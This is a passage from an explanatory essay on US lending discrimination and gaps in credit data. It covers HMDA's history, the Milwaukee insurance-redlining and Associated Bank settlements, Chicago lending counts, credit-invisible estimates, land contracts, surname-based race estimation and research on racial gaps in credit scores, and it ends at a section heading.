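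In *The Community Reinvestment Act* (1999), the finance professor George Benston disputes that the law grew out of a desire to prevent racial discrimination and attributes it partly to white homeowners, particularly in Chicago. His view conflicts less with the organizers' account than it first appears to. When lenders abandoned a neighborhood because Black families were arriving, the white owners who remained had trouble finding buyers who could get a mortgage. These owners had their own reasons to want the figures, even if they cared little about how Black applicants were treated.

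President Gerald Ford's administration had repeatedly opposed the disclosure requirement as a paperwork burden. On December 31, 1975, the last day for a decision, White House aide Jim Cannon (1975) nevertheless advised Ford in *S. 1281* to sign the bill, which also dealt with interest rates on deposits. The budget office had attached a warning that the new figures would "reveal what has happened but not necessarily why", arguing that lenders might avoid a risky area whatever the race of its residents.

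In the first disclosures, banks, savings and loans and credit unions reported the number and total value of their mortgages in each census tract, an area of a few thousand people, but not the borrowers' race or how many applicants they had refused. *The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act at Thirty-Five* (Fishbein and Essene, 2010) describes how anyone who wanted the figures had to collect paper copies from each lender until Congress passed amendments in 1980 that required regulators to compile them.

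Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) data contain nothing about the 1950s and 1960s. In 1989 Congress required lenders to report applications, refusals and each applicant's race, sex and income, starting with data for 1990. For the earlier years they cover, HMDA data can show that few loans went to a Black neighborhood but not whether lenders had turned its residents down.

The expanded figures started an argument that continues today. In 1991 two Federal Reserve researchers, Glenn Canner and Dolores Smith, reported that lenders refused Black applicants more often than white applicants with the same income. In *NAACP v. American Family Mutual Insurance Company* (1992), the federal appeals judge Frank Easterbrook listed several possible reasons. Lenders might have discriminated. Black applicants might have asked for loans that were larger relative to their wealth, which the data did not include.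 They might also have had trouble getting homeowners insurance, possibly because of their race. The case before Easterbrook, which came from Milwaukee, concerned this last possibility.

### Insurance in Milwaukee

A mortgage lender wants the house insured because the house secures the loan. If no insurer will cover a neighborhood, even a willing lender has little reason to lend there. The lender's records may then show a refusal, or no application at all, without any sign that insurers caused it.

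In 1979, civil rights advisory committees investigating insurance redlining found discriminatory marketing patterns, according to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights. They recommended an inquiry in Illinois and urged Congress to extend the Fair Housing Act to property insurers. In July 1990, the NAACP and Black homeowners in Milwaukee sued American Family Mutual Insurance under the existing law, alleging that it refused to insure homes in mostly Black neighborhoods or offered worse terms there.

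The trial judge dismissed the Fair Housing Act claim because he thought the act did not cover insurance. Easterbrook's court reversed him in October 1992, reasoning that buyers who cannot get insurance often cannot get a loan, and so cannot buy a house. The ruling did not decide whether American Family had discriminated, because at that stage the court had to assume that the plaintiffs could prove intentional discrimination. Easterbrook stressed that charging more for a higher risk of fire or theft differs from charging more because of race.

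The Justice Department then filed its own suit, and the parties settled in July 1995, before trial. A map poster from the UW–Madison Department of Geography's *Landscapes of Discrimination* project reports that the evidence included a supervisor's handwritten note telling an agent to "quit writing all those blacks". If the report is accurate, the note would be direct evidence of intent, but no court ruled on it. The settlement, which appears in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Housing And Civil Enforcement Cases Documents*, says there had been no findings of fact and that American Family neither admitted nor denied the claims.

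American Family agreed to spend $9.5 million on community programs, such as cheaper loans to buy or repair homes in Black neighborhoods, and $5 million on compensation. The compensation fund was to pay $10,000 to each person the company had wrongly refused or given worse terms, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *U.S. v. American Family Mutual Insurance Company*.

The company's old rules show how past discrimination can enter an apparently neutral decision. Before the company changed them, an owner could get a policy that would pay to rebuild a home only if the home's market value was at least 80 percent of the estimated cost of replacing it. A house that would cost $100,000 to rebuild but sell for only $60,000 failed the test even if its roof and wiring were perfect. An insurer has some reason for such a rule, because the owner could profit from burning down a house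 insured for more than its sale price. But the rule also excluded sound houses in neighborhoods where prices were low, including places where years of scarce credit had helped to lower them.

American Family dropped the 80 percent requirement and lowered the minimum for standard replacement coverage to 40 percent, so the owner of the $60,000 house could buy it. The company also agreed to stop judging a house by its age or the condition of its neighborhood.

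The company kept using credit bureau reports, which it considered helpful, but agreed to set objective standards for them. In mostly Black neighborhoods, two designated managers had to approve any refusal based on credit. In the agreement, the parties singled out the use of credit reports as a practice to watch for possible discrimination, so they already saw in 1995 that information about one kind of risk could restrict access to a different product.

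The settlement also created records that HMDA does not require lenders to keep. American Family's agents in Milwaukee County had to log the name and address of everyone who asked about homeowners insurance, including people who never applied. The company also had to pay for at least 50 paired tests a year, in which people of different races pose as similar customers and compare how agents treat them. An inquiry log can show that an agent discouraged someone from applying, and paired tests can show that agents treat equally risky customers differently.

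Ordinary lending data are less informative. In a study of 2014 mortgages, NCRC found that Black residents made up 16 percent of the Milwaukee metropolitan area's population but received only 4 percent of the loans. The population includes children, people who were content to rent, and people who could not afford a house, so lenders' refusals could account for much of the gap or only a little of it.

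### The federal case against Associated Bank

In May 2015, Associated Bank of Green Bay, Wisconsin, settled a federal complaint covering both cities. HUD alleged disparate treatment, meaning that the bank had treated people worse because of their race or national origin. HUD (2015) accused the bank of denying mortgages to qualified Black and Hispanic applicants from 2008 to 2010. It also alleged that, compared with other lenders, the bank made few loans in mostly minority census tracts while lending in mostly white tracts nearby.

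This evidence is stronger than a simple count of loans because it compares a bank with other lenders. Suppose that all lenders together make 1,000 loans in a city's minority tracts and 10,000 elsewhere, and that one bank makes 10 of the loans in the minority tracts and 500 of those elsewhere. The bank has 1 percent of the market in minority tracts and 5 percent elsewhere. Low demand could explain why the minority tracts received only 1,000 loans, but not why this bank made so few of them when other lenders found borrowers there. HUD made this kind of comparison for 2008 to 2013 in five metropolitan areas and considered the differences statistically significant, according to the law firm Goodwin (2015).

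A low market share can have other causes. The bank might have specialized in large mortgages or had few branches nearby, although the choice of where to open branches can itself be discriminatory. The law firm Orrick observes in *Redlining Cases in 2015 and a New Discrimination Standard* (2016) that HUD's allegations appear to have rested entirely on statistics. Besides market share, HUD cited higher denial rates for Black and Hispanic applicants, but raw denial rates do not account for any differences in applicants' finances.

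Associated Bank denied the allegations and settled, so no court ruled on them. Its chief executive, Philip Flynn, said the bank agreed with HUD that it could "improve our performance" in some of the neighborhoods it served.

HUD put the value of the settlement at about $200 million, but most of that was money the bank would lend, and borrowers would have to pay it back. Over three years, the bank agreed to:

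- make nearly $200 million in mortgage loans in minority tracts in and around Chicago, Milwaukee and several other places;
- spend nearly $10 million on lower interest rates and help with down payments and closing costs;
- provide nearly $3 million for home repairs;
- spend $1.4 million on marketing and $1.35 million on community reinvestment and on education and training in fair lending;
- open four loan offices, three in the Chicago area and one in the Milwaukee area;
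- have a second person review every residential loan that it denied.

The direct spending comes to less than $16 million. It is unclear how much of the lending was new. HUD described the $200 million as an increase in lending, whereas Associated Bank (2015) said its commitments would produce almost that amount "when combined with the company's current lending efforts".

### Counting Chicago's home loans

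*Where Banks Don't Lend*, by the radio station WBEZ and the nonprofit newsroom City Bureau, is the largest recent count of home purchase lending in Chicago. It covers all 168,859 home purchase loans in the city, worth $57.4 billion, that lenders reported under HMDA from 2012 through 2018. Majority-white neighborhoods received 68.1 percent of the money, majority-Black neighborhoods 8.1 percent, and majority-Latino neighborhoods 8.7 percent, although the city has similar numbers of each. Lenders put more money into Lincoln Park, a single mostly white area, than into all the majority-Black neighborhoods combined.

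House prices explain part of this gap. White neighborhoods received 8.4 times as much money as Black neighborhoods but about four times as many loans, so the average loan in a white neighborhood was roughly twice as large. If every loan had been the same size, white neighborhoods would still have received about four times as much money.

JPMorgan Chase lent 41 times as much in white neighborhoods as in Black ones, a much wider gap than the industry's. It held $80 million in deposits at two branches in Chatham, a historically middle-class Black neighborhood, and made 23 home purchase loans there in seven years. Chase gave WBEZ no reason for its wider gap. As with Associated Bank, low demand across a neighborhood cannot easily explain why one lender's record is much worse than its competitors'.

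Lenders objected that WBEZ had not compared loan demand or borrowers' qualifications across neighborhoods. Bank of America added that the count excluded refinancing, which made up 57 percent of its lending in the city. WBEZ had excluded refinancing to avoid counting the same capital twice, and found that Bank of America's gap was narrower for refinancing but still wider than the industry's.

The objection about demand and qualifications is valid but limited. Suppose 1,000 people apply for mortgages in one neighborhood and 250 in another, and lenders approve 80 percent of each group. They make 800 loans in the first neighborhood and 200 in the second, a fourfold gap despite equal approval rates. The loan counts would be the same if 1,000 people applied in each neighborhood and lenders approved 80 percent in the first and 20 percent in the second. WBEZ deliberately studied the flow of money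 into neighborhoods instead of denial rates, so readers cannot use its figures to distinguish between these cases.

Even a comparison of denial rates would not show whether lenders had discriminated. Fishbein and Essene compare HMDA data to a thermometer, which can register a fever without identifying the illness. Lenders might refuse more applicants in one neighborhood because the applicants have weaker finances, or because the houses need repairs that a standard mortgage does not cover. Equal denial rates would not rule out discrimination either. If residents expect unfair treatment and only those with excellent finances apply, lenders who treat them fairly should refuse a smaller share of them than of applicants elsewhere.

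Earlier discrimination can also reduce demand for loans. A family that overpaid a speculator in 1958 may have had no house to leave to its children, and those children may never have saved enough for a down payment. If they never applied for a loan, the data would not include them as rejected applicants. Strong interest in buying, on the other hand, does not prove that lenders are turning away creditworthy borrowers. Asiaha Butler, who leads a residents' association in Englewood, told WBEZ about rooms with 150 people willing to buy there, while three major banks made just 33 purchase loans in Englewood and West Englewood in seven years. Nobody reported how many of those people applied or could have afforded a loan.

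Problems can also go unrecorded when a loan is completed. Nedra Sims Fears, who runs a group promoting homeownership in Chatham, agreed to buy a house there for $160,000 and planned $200,000 of renovations. She and her husband had good incomes, credit scores and savings. Appraisers valued the renovated house at only $300,000, which was $60,000 less than the purchase and renovations would cost. Her lender suggested asking the seller to lower the price, but she refused and put in $60,000 of her family's savings to get the loan. A count of loans doesn't distinguish hers from any other. A buyer with the same income and credit score but without the $60,000 might have had to give up the house.

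## People and loans missing from the records

People who never apply for a loan are only one of the gaps in lenders' records. There are four main gaps, and an automated lender handles each one differently:

- No credit file. Someone who has only ever paid cash or borrowed from relatives may be credit invisible, meaning that no national credit bureau has a file on her. The lender's software asks for her record and gets nothing back.
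- An unscored record. The bureau has a file, but it is too old or too slight for the scoring model to produce a score. It might contain a single credit card that the owner closed years ago.
- An unseen loan. The borrower has a file, and perhaps a good score, but the bureau does not know about one of her loans. Her file then leaves out both what she owes on it and what she has repaid.
- A discouraged applicant. Someone who could repay a loan never asks for one, because she expects a refusal or a loan officer puts her off. Her credit file may be excellent, but no lender ever looks at it.

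A thin file, which has few accounts or a short history, may still receive a score, so it is not a missing record in any of these senses.

### Counting people without a file or a score

For ten years, the standard figures came from a 2015 report by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which estimated that 11.0 percent of US adults, or 25.9 million people, had no credit file in December 2010. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara, 2025) cut that figure roughly in half and added estimates for December 2020.

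| Share of US adults | 2010, first published | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit file | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| Unscored record | 8.3% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| – too old to score | 4.1% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| – too little information | 4.2% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| Scored record | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |

The error came from the way the CFPB counts people who have no file. It takes the Census Bureau's number of adults, subtracts the estimated number with a file, and treats everyone left over as credit invisible. For its 2015 report, the CFPB estimated the number of files from a sample of one in 48. After publishing the report, it discovered that the sample contained no files that held only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. It had therefore counted people with such files as credit invisible.

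A smaller error worked in the opposite direction. The 2015 report had counted as unscored the people whose files contained only inquiries, the notes a bureau makes when a lender asks about someone. An inquiry suggests that a person looked for credit, not that she used any. Moving these people into the no-file group raised its share to 12.0 percent and lowered the unscored share from 8.3 to 7.4 percent. Kambara then switched to a new sample that included the missing files, which lowered the no-file share to 5.8 percent and raised the unscored share to 12.7 percent.

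The combined share of adults with no file or no score fell only slightly, from 19.3 to 18.5 percent, so the 2015 report's estimate that about one in five adults had no credit score was nearly right. But the bureaus already had a file on roughly half of the people the report described as invisible to them. Often the file held only a debt in collection or a closed account, which is rarely enough for a score.

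Both gaps shrank over the following decade. By 2020, about 7.0 million adults had no file and about 25 million had an unscored record. The first number is sensitive to small errors because it is the difference between the country's 258 million adults and the roughly 251 million who had a file. If the CFPB overcounted adults with a file by 1 percent, the true number without one was 9.5 million.

Some people may be counted more than once because bureaus sometimes split one person's accounts across several files. Kambara tried to remove these fragments by discarding any file that disappeared within four years, but any fragment that lasted longer would still count as a separate person. The unscored figure also depends on the scoring model. The CFPB used a single commercial model, and others can score some of the files it could not score.

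People also still cite the 2015 report for its finding that Black and Hispanic adults were more likely than white adults to have no file. Kambara leaves revising that breakdown to future work. Halving each group's figure would not correct it, because the omitted files may have been more common in some groups than in others.

Suppose the old method found no file for 14 percent of one group and 10 percent of another. If the omitted files belonged to 5 percent of each group, the correct figures would be 9 and 5 percent, and the gap would still be 4 points. If they belonged to 8 percent of the first group and 4 percent of the second, both figures would be 6 percent and the gap would disappear. Instead, the groups would differ in how many people had unscored records.

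The omitted files were mainly collections and closed accounts, so the old method would have overcounted people without credit records most in groups with many debts in collection. Researchers have found that about 91 percent of people have a credit file by age 30, with little difference by race. The faulty sample may have caused part or even most of the old racial gap, but no one can tell until the CFPB publishes a corrected breakdown by race.

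### Land contracts that leave no public record

Buyers still use land contracts, the arrangement through which speculators sold houses to Black families in postwar Chicago. In August 2026, Pew Charitable Trusts, a nonprofit research organization, reported that local governments had recorded about 715,000 of these contracts since 2005, including about 410,000 for single-family homes. Land contracts financed 0.4 percent of single-family home sales nationally, but 1.5 percent in Wisconsin and 2.9 percent in Michigan.

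These figures are too low because many contracts never reach the county recorder. Only 12 states require sellers to record them, and enforcement is often weak. HMDA data also leave out land contracts (also called "contracts for deed"), as the CFPB's *Report on Contract for Deed Lending* (2024) notes.

Estimates of how many contracts go unrecorded conflict. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Land Contracts Pose 5 Major Risks for Homebuyers* (2024) reports that in a survey of 282 current and former buyers, 78 percent said their contract was on record, 10 percent said it was not, and the rest did not know. Fed Communities' *Built to fail?* reports that some legal practitioners believe three-quarters to four-fifths of contracts go unrecorded.

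Pew's other figures suggest that fewer contracts were recorded than buyers believed. Pew estimated that 689,000 households were buying a home on a land contract. If 78 percent of those contracts were recorded, property records would contain about 537,000. But Pew found only 383,000 residential contracts in property records from 2005 to 2022, and many of those had presumably ended. Some buyers may have assumed that signing a contract also recorded it.

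The mismatch is not conclusive, because the true number behind the 689,000 estimate could be anywhere from 371,000 to 1 million. At the low end, the buyers' answers would fit the property records. The practitioners' estimate has a different weakness, since lawyers tend to meet buyers whose deals have gone wrong. A substantial share of contracts is probably missing, but the evidence does not show whether that share is closer to a quarter or three-quarters.

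### Who buys on contract, and why

Most land contract buyers are white, but Black buyers are overrepresented. In *Statement for the Record*, written for a Senate subcommittee, Kravitz (2023) reports that 15 percent of land contract buyers were Black, compared with 8 percent of homeowners. The 15 percent figure comes from Pew's survey of 282 people, so it represents only about 42 respondents. About four in ten buyers paid a business, and only one in ten paid a family member.

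Some businesses concentrated on Black neighborhoods. After the 2008 financial crisis, the investment firm Harbour Portfolio Advisors bought 6,700 houses for an average of about $8,000 each. In Atlanta, it often priced houses at $40,000 to $50,000. There, 84 percent of its properties were in majority-Black census blocks, although Black residents made up only 32 percent of the city. The CFPB took these figures from news reports and the National Consumer Law Center, and they describe only one large seller.

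The pattern differs on a broader measure that counts any alternative to a mortgage. Among people who had ever borrowed to buy a home, 34 percent of Hispanic borrowers had used one, compared with 23 percent of Black borrowers and 19 percent of white borrowers, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' 2022 brief *Millions of Americans Have Used Risky Financing Arrangements to Buy Homes*. But this measure includes personal property loans for manufactured homes, which lenders report under HMDA, so it overstates how much home lending is missing from the records.

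Some people buy homes through land contracts because lenders make few small mortgages. A small loan costs a lender about as much to process as a large one but earns less. In seven states with usable price data, Pew Charitable Trusts found that mortgages financed 28.1 percent of homes that sold for less than $150,000 and land contracts financed 2.8 percent. For more expensive homes, the figures were 68.1 and 0.9 percent. Houses that need repairs may also be hard to finance because they may not meet the standards for an ordinary mortgage. Where past discrimination helped lower home prices and worsen housing conditions, it can therefore push a buyer toward a land contract even if her finances are sound.

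Pew also tested the link with mortgages statistically, using yearly county data from the nine states with the most recorded contracts. When the share of homes bought with a mortgage was 10 percentage points higher, the share bought on contract, which averaged 2.7 percent, was about 0.4 points lower. The estimated difference ranged from 0.3 to 0.8 points across versions of the model. One version followed the same counties over time, so lasting differences between counties cannot explain its result.

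Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because each purchase counts under only one type of financing. In the average county, mortgages financed 53.5 percent of sales, leaving 46.5 percent for land contracts, cash and everything else. If the mortgage share rose by 10 points and all other types shrank in proportion, land contracts, at 2.7 percent of sales, would fall by about 0.6 points (10 × 2.7/46.5). The estimate of 0.4 points is smaller than this, so it does not show that new mortgages go especially to people who would otherwise buy on contract. Pew also measured how many buyers used mortgages, not how many could have obtained one.

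Pew describes land contracts as more common in racially diverse areas in its summary, but the share of residents who were not white had no statistically significant effect in its two main models. This does not rule out discrimination, because the models hold mortgage use constant. If lenders made fewer mortgages in Black neighborhoods and buyers there turned to contracts, the models would show this as an effect of mortgage use, not race. County-level data may also hide differences between neighborhoods.

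### Whether the payments reach a credit bureau

Home buyers' payments under seller financing usually seem to go unreported to credit bureaus. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Contract For Deed* says that buyers' payments are not reported to credit reporting companies. Experian's *What Is Seller Financing on a Home?* says that the payments may not appear in credit reports, and that a lender typically has to operate as a business before it can report to a bureau. If so, most buyers who pay an individual seller have no direct way to get their payments into a credit file.

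Some businesses that could report to the credit bureaus may not do so, but others do. The company that collected payments on Harbour's contracts for deed sent information to the bureaus, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Settles with Contract for Deed Companies*, which describes a 2020 settlement. The CFPB also found that the company lacked adequate procedures for keeping the information accurate. No national figure appears to exist for the share of contracts that sellers report.

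Suppose two neighbors each pay $600 a month for seven years, one on a mortgage and the other on a land contract that the seller does not report. The mortgage borrower's file shows 84 on-time payments, and the contract buyer's file shows none. If the contract buyer then stops paying, the seller can pass the debt to a collector, who may report it. Her file would then show the unpaid debt but not her seven years of payments.

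The missing payment history can matter before the contract ends, because some contracts require a balloon payment, a large final sum that many buyers can cover only with a mortgage. In Pew's survey of buyers, 14 percent said their contract disclosed a balloon payment. To get the mortgage, a buyer has to persuade a lender that she pays reliably, but the best evidence, her payments on the same house, may not be in her credit file.

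### People who do not apply

Land contract buyers also include people who want to own a home but do not apply for a mortgage. Kravitz reports that 55 percent of buyers had applied for one before signing their contract, and that 97 percent of those said a lender had approved or preapproved them. Lenders therefore considered many contract buyers qualified. However, preapproval does not guarantee a loan, and a lender may be satisfied with the borrower but still refuse to finance a cheap or dilapidated house.

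The other 45 percent had not applied, but only some of them were discouraged. Buyers told Pew they chose contracts because they believed they could not get a mortgage, but also because contracts closed faster or cost less up front. Some of those who expected a refusal may have been right despite the high approval rate among applicants, since people who think they will qualify are more likely to apply.

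The survey also covers only people who went on to buy a home, so it misses anyone who gave up and kept renting. To find discouraged applicants, researchers would need something like the inquiry logs that American Family had to keep in Milwaukee. In July 2026, the CFPB narrowed its ban on discouraging applicants, so the law now gives them less protection.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

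Even when a loan is on file, the borrower's race is usually missing. Federal rules generally bar lenders from recording it outside the mortgage market, and credit files do not contain it. Anyone comparing how lenders treat Black and white applicants for car loans or credit cards must first estimate each applicant's race.

A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines an applicant's surname with her address. Census data show what share of people with a given surname belong to each racial group, and what share of each group lives in a given area. The method multiplies the two:

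P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) ÷ the sum of the same product for every race.

Suppose 40 percent of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60 percent are white, and her neighborhood contains 4 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 of every 100,000 white Americans. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white. The estimated chance that she is Black is 1.6/(1.6 + 0.6), or about 73 percent.

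The formula assumes that, within each racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. It works best in segregated cities, where an address reveals more about race. It may classify a Black family in a mostly white suburb as white, especially if the family's surname is common among white people.

Mistakes in labeling applicants' race can make a disparity look smaller than it is. Suppose lenders approve 60 percent of Black applicants and 80 percent of white applicants. If a fifth of the people labeled Black are white, the approval rate for that group appears to be 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 80 = 64 percent. If a tenth of the people labeled white are Black, the rate for that group appears to be 78 percent, and the 20-point gap appears to be 14 points.

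The mistakes can also make a disparity look larger. If Black applicants in white suburbs have higher incomes and the method labels them white, those still labeled Black are poorer than Black applicants as a whole. Lenders will approve a smaller share of them, and the estimated gap may be too wide. An estimate based on names and addresses can still reveal a large disparity, but it is weak evidence about a small one.

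### The delayed small-business data

Congress tried to close this gap for small businesses with Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which requires lenders to report data on small businesses' credit applications. One purpose was to help enforce fair lending law, according to FBT Gibbons' *CFPB Narrows Section 1071 Rule Reshaping Coverage for Small Business Lenders*. The CFPB did not issue a full rule until 2023. Lawsuits in three jurisdictions then led to suspended deadlines for some lenders, and the CFPB moved the first deadline to July 2026, according to America's Credit Unions' *CFPB finalizes extended compliance dates for small business lending data rule*.

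In May 2026 the CFPB replaced that rule with a narrower one, which KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) summarizes. Lenders now have until January 1, 2028, to start collecting data. The new rule covers only lenders that make at least 1,000 small-business loans a year for two years in a row, up from 100. It also lowers the maximum annual revenue of a "small business" from $5 million to $1 million. It excludes farm loans and merchant cash advances, in which a business sells part of its future revenue for cash upfront.

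Lenders will no longer have to report why they refused an application or what they charged for a loan. They also won't have to use detailed categories of race and ethnicity, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*. The first reports will reach the CFPB in 2029. The CFPB won't decide whether to make them public until it has at least a year of data, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Substantially Scales Back Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*.

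The data should eventually show whether large lenders refuse Black-owned businesses more often than white-owned ones, without anyone having to guess race from a name. They will not include prices, so they will not show whether the Black-owned businesses that got loans paid more. A business that borrows from a bank making 900 business loans a year will not appear in the data.

### How much complete absence can explain

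Only about 2.7 percent of adults had no credit file in 2020, so missing files are unlikely to explain most of a large racial gap in lending. Suppose that 5 percent of Black adults and 2 percent of white adults have no file, that everyone applies for a loan, and that lenders refuse everyone without a file. Among people with files, lenders approve 70 percent of Black applicants and 85 percent of white applicants, a gap of 15 percentage points. Counting people without files widens the gap to only about 17 points.

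Overall approval rates would then be 66.5 percent for Black applicants and 83.3 percent for white applicants, a gap of 16.8 points. If lenders approved people without files at the same rate as others in their group, the gap would be 15 points. Missing files therefore account for only 1.8 points of the gap, even though lenders in this example refuse everyone without a file. The share of each racial group without files is invented, but the national total limits how much larger those shares could be.

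Unscored records could matter more because they affect more than three times as many people. Land contracts are too rare to explain much of a national gap, though they could matter more in parts of Michigan or Wisconsin. The effect of discouragement is the hardest to put an upper limit on, because no one has counted the people who never apply.

Lenders have a record to judge for the 87.5 percent of adults who have a score. That record may omit a land contract or years of rent, but any difference in how automated lenders treat these adults depends mainly on what is in their records and how the software uses that information.

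## Records skewed by unpaid bills and low home values

A record can mislead even when every entry is correct. A record is skewed if it captures some groups' failures more fully than their successes, or if it contains prices lowered by past discrimination. Credit files tend to include unpaid bills and leave out paid ones. Property valuations repeat old prices, whatever the reason for them.

### Bills that reach the file only when unpaid

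Suppose a tenant pays her rent on time for five years and pays all but the last of her 60 phone bills, which she misses when she moves. The phone company hands the debt to a collector, who reports it to a credit bureau. If neither her landlord nor the phone company reports to the bureau, her file shows only the missed bill, even though she paid the other 119. A homeowner who made 60 mortgage payments and missed one of 60 credit card bills has been just as reliable, but her file shows all 120 bills.

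The two files differ because reporting is voluntary. Banks usually report both on-time and missed payments. Landlords and utilities mostly don't report, but debt collectors often do, and their entries rarely contain positive information, according to CrossState's *CFPB Finds One-Third Decline in Collections Items on Consumer Credit Reports*.

Experian's *The Benefits of Reporting Positive Rental Payments* acknowledges that paying rent on time has traditionally done nothing for apartment residents' credit reports. TransUnion found that the share of consumers whose rent payments reach a bureau rose from 11 percent in 2024 to 13 percent in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *TransUnion Says More Rent Payments Being Reported to Credit Reporting Agencies* (2025). Unpaid rent can badly damage a credit record when a collector reports it. Rental debts were the smallest category of collection entries but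 had the highest median amount, $1,259, in the CFPB's *Third-Party Debt Collections Tradelines Reporting* (2023).

This asymmetry affects renters and phone customers of every race. It skews credit records by race if one group makes more of its payments in ways that credit bureaus don't see, or falls behind on more of these bills. Black households are more likely than white households to rent, so fewer of them have mortgage payments on their records.

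### Linking credit files to census and tax records

Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked one bureau's credit files with census responses and federal tax returns for more than 25 million people. They took each person's race from census answers rather than guessing it from a surname or address. One sample is a random 1 percent of people with Social Security numbers who appear in the 2000 or 2010 census. The other covers people born from 1978 to 1985, whom the researchers matched to the parents who claimed them as dependents. The bureau supplied a snapshot of each file every four years from 2004 to 2020, along with a VantageScore 4.0.

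Among Black people at age 30, 94 percent had a credit file, about the same as the 91 percent in the whole population. Black people had 10 accounts on average, compared with 11 for white people.

These figures imply that 9 percent of 30-year-olds had no file, far more than the CFPB's estimate of 2.7 percent for all adults. Bakker and colleagues think the CFPB's method of subtracting files from the adult population undercounts people without files, because some files belong to people who have moved abroad. Their own data are also incomplete, because the census misses some people and the Census Bureau could assign the identifier needed for linking to about 92 percent of white people's records but only 88 percent of Black people's.

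The racial differences in what the files contained were large:

| Group | Average score, 2020 | Median score, 2020 | At least 90 days late on a debt in the four years before age 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 746 | 779 | 20% |
| White | 719 | 743 | 36% |
| Hispanic | 670 | 671 | 50% |
| Black | 621 | 604 | 73% |

Black people's average credit score was 95 points lower than white people's at age 25 and still 92 points lower at age 60. Among people whose parents had the same income rank, the gap was 75 points on average.

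The most common source of serious delinquency was non-medical debt in collection, which affected more than 36 percent of Black 30-year-olds over two years. Most of these debts were unpaid phone, television, electricity and gas bills, and the average balance was about $984. Medical bills, which VantageScore 4.0 no longer counts, came next at 24 percent, followed by credit cards at 15 percent, student loans at 14 percent and car loans at 10 percent.

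Bakker and colleagues then examined which parts of the file produced the gap in scores, using 2008 data for the cohort born from 1978 to 1985. They gave extra weight to Black people whose files resembled white people's in some respect until the two groups matched, then measured how much of the 88-point gap remained. Matching the groups on authorized-user accounts, such as a parent's credit card, removed 12 percent of the gap. Matching them on the age and type of their first account removed another 1 percent, and matching them on late payments, collections and bankruptcies removed a further 65 percent. Because late payments are an input to the score, this result shows which input differed most but not why more Black people had fallen behind.

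### Income, wealth, parents and hometowns

To look for an explanation, the researchers examined late payments. From 2004 to 2008, when the cohort was in its twenties, the share with no serious delinquency was 37 percentage points lower among Black people than among white people.

Low income is the obvious suspect. Bakker and colleagues ranked everyone by income from 0 to 100 and found that each additional point went with a 0.35-point lower chance of delinquency. Black people ranked about 16 points lower on average. The share of the gap that income can account for is therefore

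0.35 × 16 ÷ 37 ≈ 15 percent.

Accounting for each person's position in the income distribution over five years raised the share to 19 percent. Adding wealth raised it to 33 percent, although the researchers had detailed wealth data for only about 7,200 people. The gap was still 22 points among the 232,000 people with incomes above $100,000 in all five years. It was 37 points among those who always had more than $300,000, but that group had only 4,100 people of all races.

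Bakker and colleagues consider these shares upper limits. People with higher incomes probably have other advantages that help them pay their bills, and the calculation counts part of the effect of those advantages as an effect of income. But imprecise data could also make the shares too low. The researchers saw only annual income, so a worker who lost two months' pay could look the same as one with a steady salary. They did ask 702 young adults about unexpected expenses, and those expenses explained less than 24 percent of the gaps in that survey.

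Parents' credit scores accounted for 37 percent of the racial gap in delinquency. This share cannot be added to the share for income and wealth because the two overlap. Parents with high scores tend to have more money and children who earn more. Parents' scores still predicted their children's late payments after the researchers accounted for both generations' income and wealth. But a parent's score reflects job losses, illnesses and the terms of old loans as well as habits that a child might copy, so the result does not show which of these mattered.

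The evidence on where children grow up comes closer to showing cause and effect. Bakker and colleagues compared children whose families moved between counties at different ages. For each extra year children spent in a county with a delinquency rate 1 percentage point lower, their risk of delinquency as adults fell by about 0.02 percentage points. A child who moves at age 5 to a county where the rate is 10 points lower would spend ten more years there than a child who moves at 15, and would have an adult risk about 2 points lower (10 × 10 × 0.02).

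Adding up these effects, the researchers attribute about 52 percent of the differences between hometowns to growing up there. They got almost the same result when they compared siblings, who were different ages when the family moved. Moves before a child's birth or after about age 25 had no comparable effect. Adult income accounted for only about a tenth of the effect.

*Credit Access in the United States* (Bogan, 2025), a set of conference comments on an earlier version of the paper, cautions that families' choices about where to live complicate such estimates. Comparing siblings accounts for differences between families, but not for every change within a family. For example, if a family moved because a parent found a better-paid job, the younger child would also benefit from the higher income for more years.

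The 52 percent figure applies to differences between counties, not to the gap between Black and white people. Bakker and colleagues' evidence on race is more tentative. When children moved, their repayment as adults shifted by about 42 percent of the difference between the two counties' residents of their own race, but by only about 10 percent of the difference for the other race. The researchers would therefore expect a smaller repayment gap between Black and white adults if they had grown up in places with smaller racial gaps in repayment.

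### What these results leave open about redlining

None of these calculations measures the effect of redlining. The study defines a hometown as a county, but lenders and federal agencies distinguished between neighborhoods. Chicago's Lawndale, where speculators sold houses on contract, and mostly white Lincoln Park are both in Cook County. The study can compare Cook County with suburban DuPage County, but it does not compare the two neighborhoods. The data also don't show which families a lender once refused.

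Past discrimination can affect credit records through more than income and wealth, so the limits on what those two factors explain do not limit its effect. If a grandfather lost his savings in a land contract and his granddaughter therefore had no money for an emergency, the calculation would count her late payment under wealth. If the loss instead kept the family in a county with poor schools, the effect might appear under childhood place. Both categories also include many things unrelated to lenders.

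Bakker and colleagues give a reason to doubt that unfair loan terms caused most of the early delinquencies. Phone and utility companies generally offer everyone the same terms, with no loan officer who could charge Black customers more. Older discrimination could still have left families with less money to pay these bills. The researchers hypothesize that children may also learn financial habits shaped by past shocks, such as the 1874 collapse of the Freedman's Savings Bank, which served formerly enslaved people.

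### Two tests of the same score

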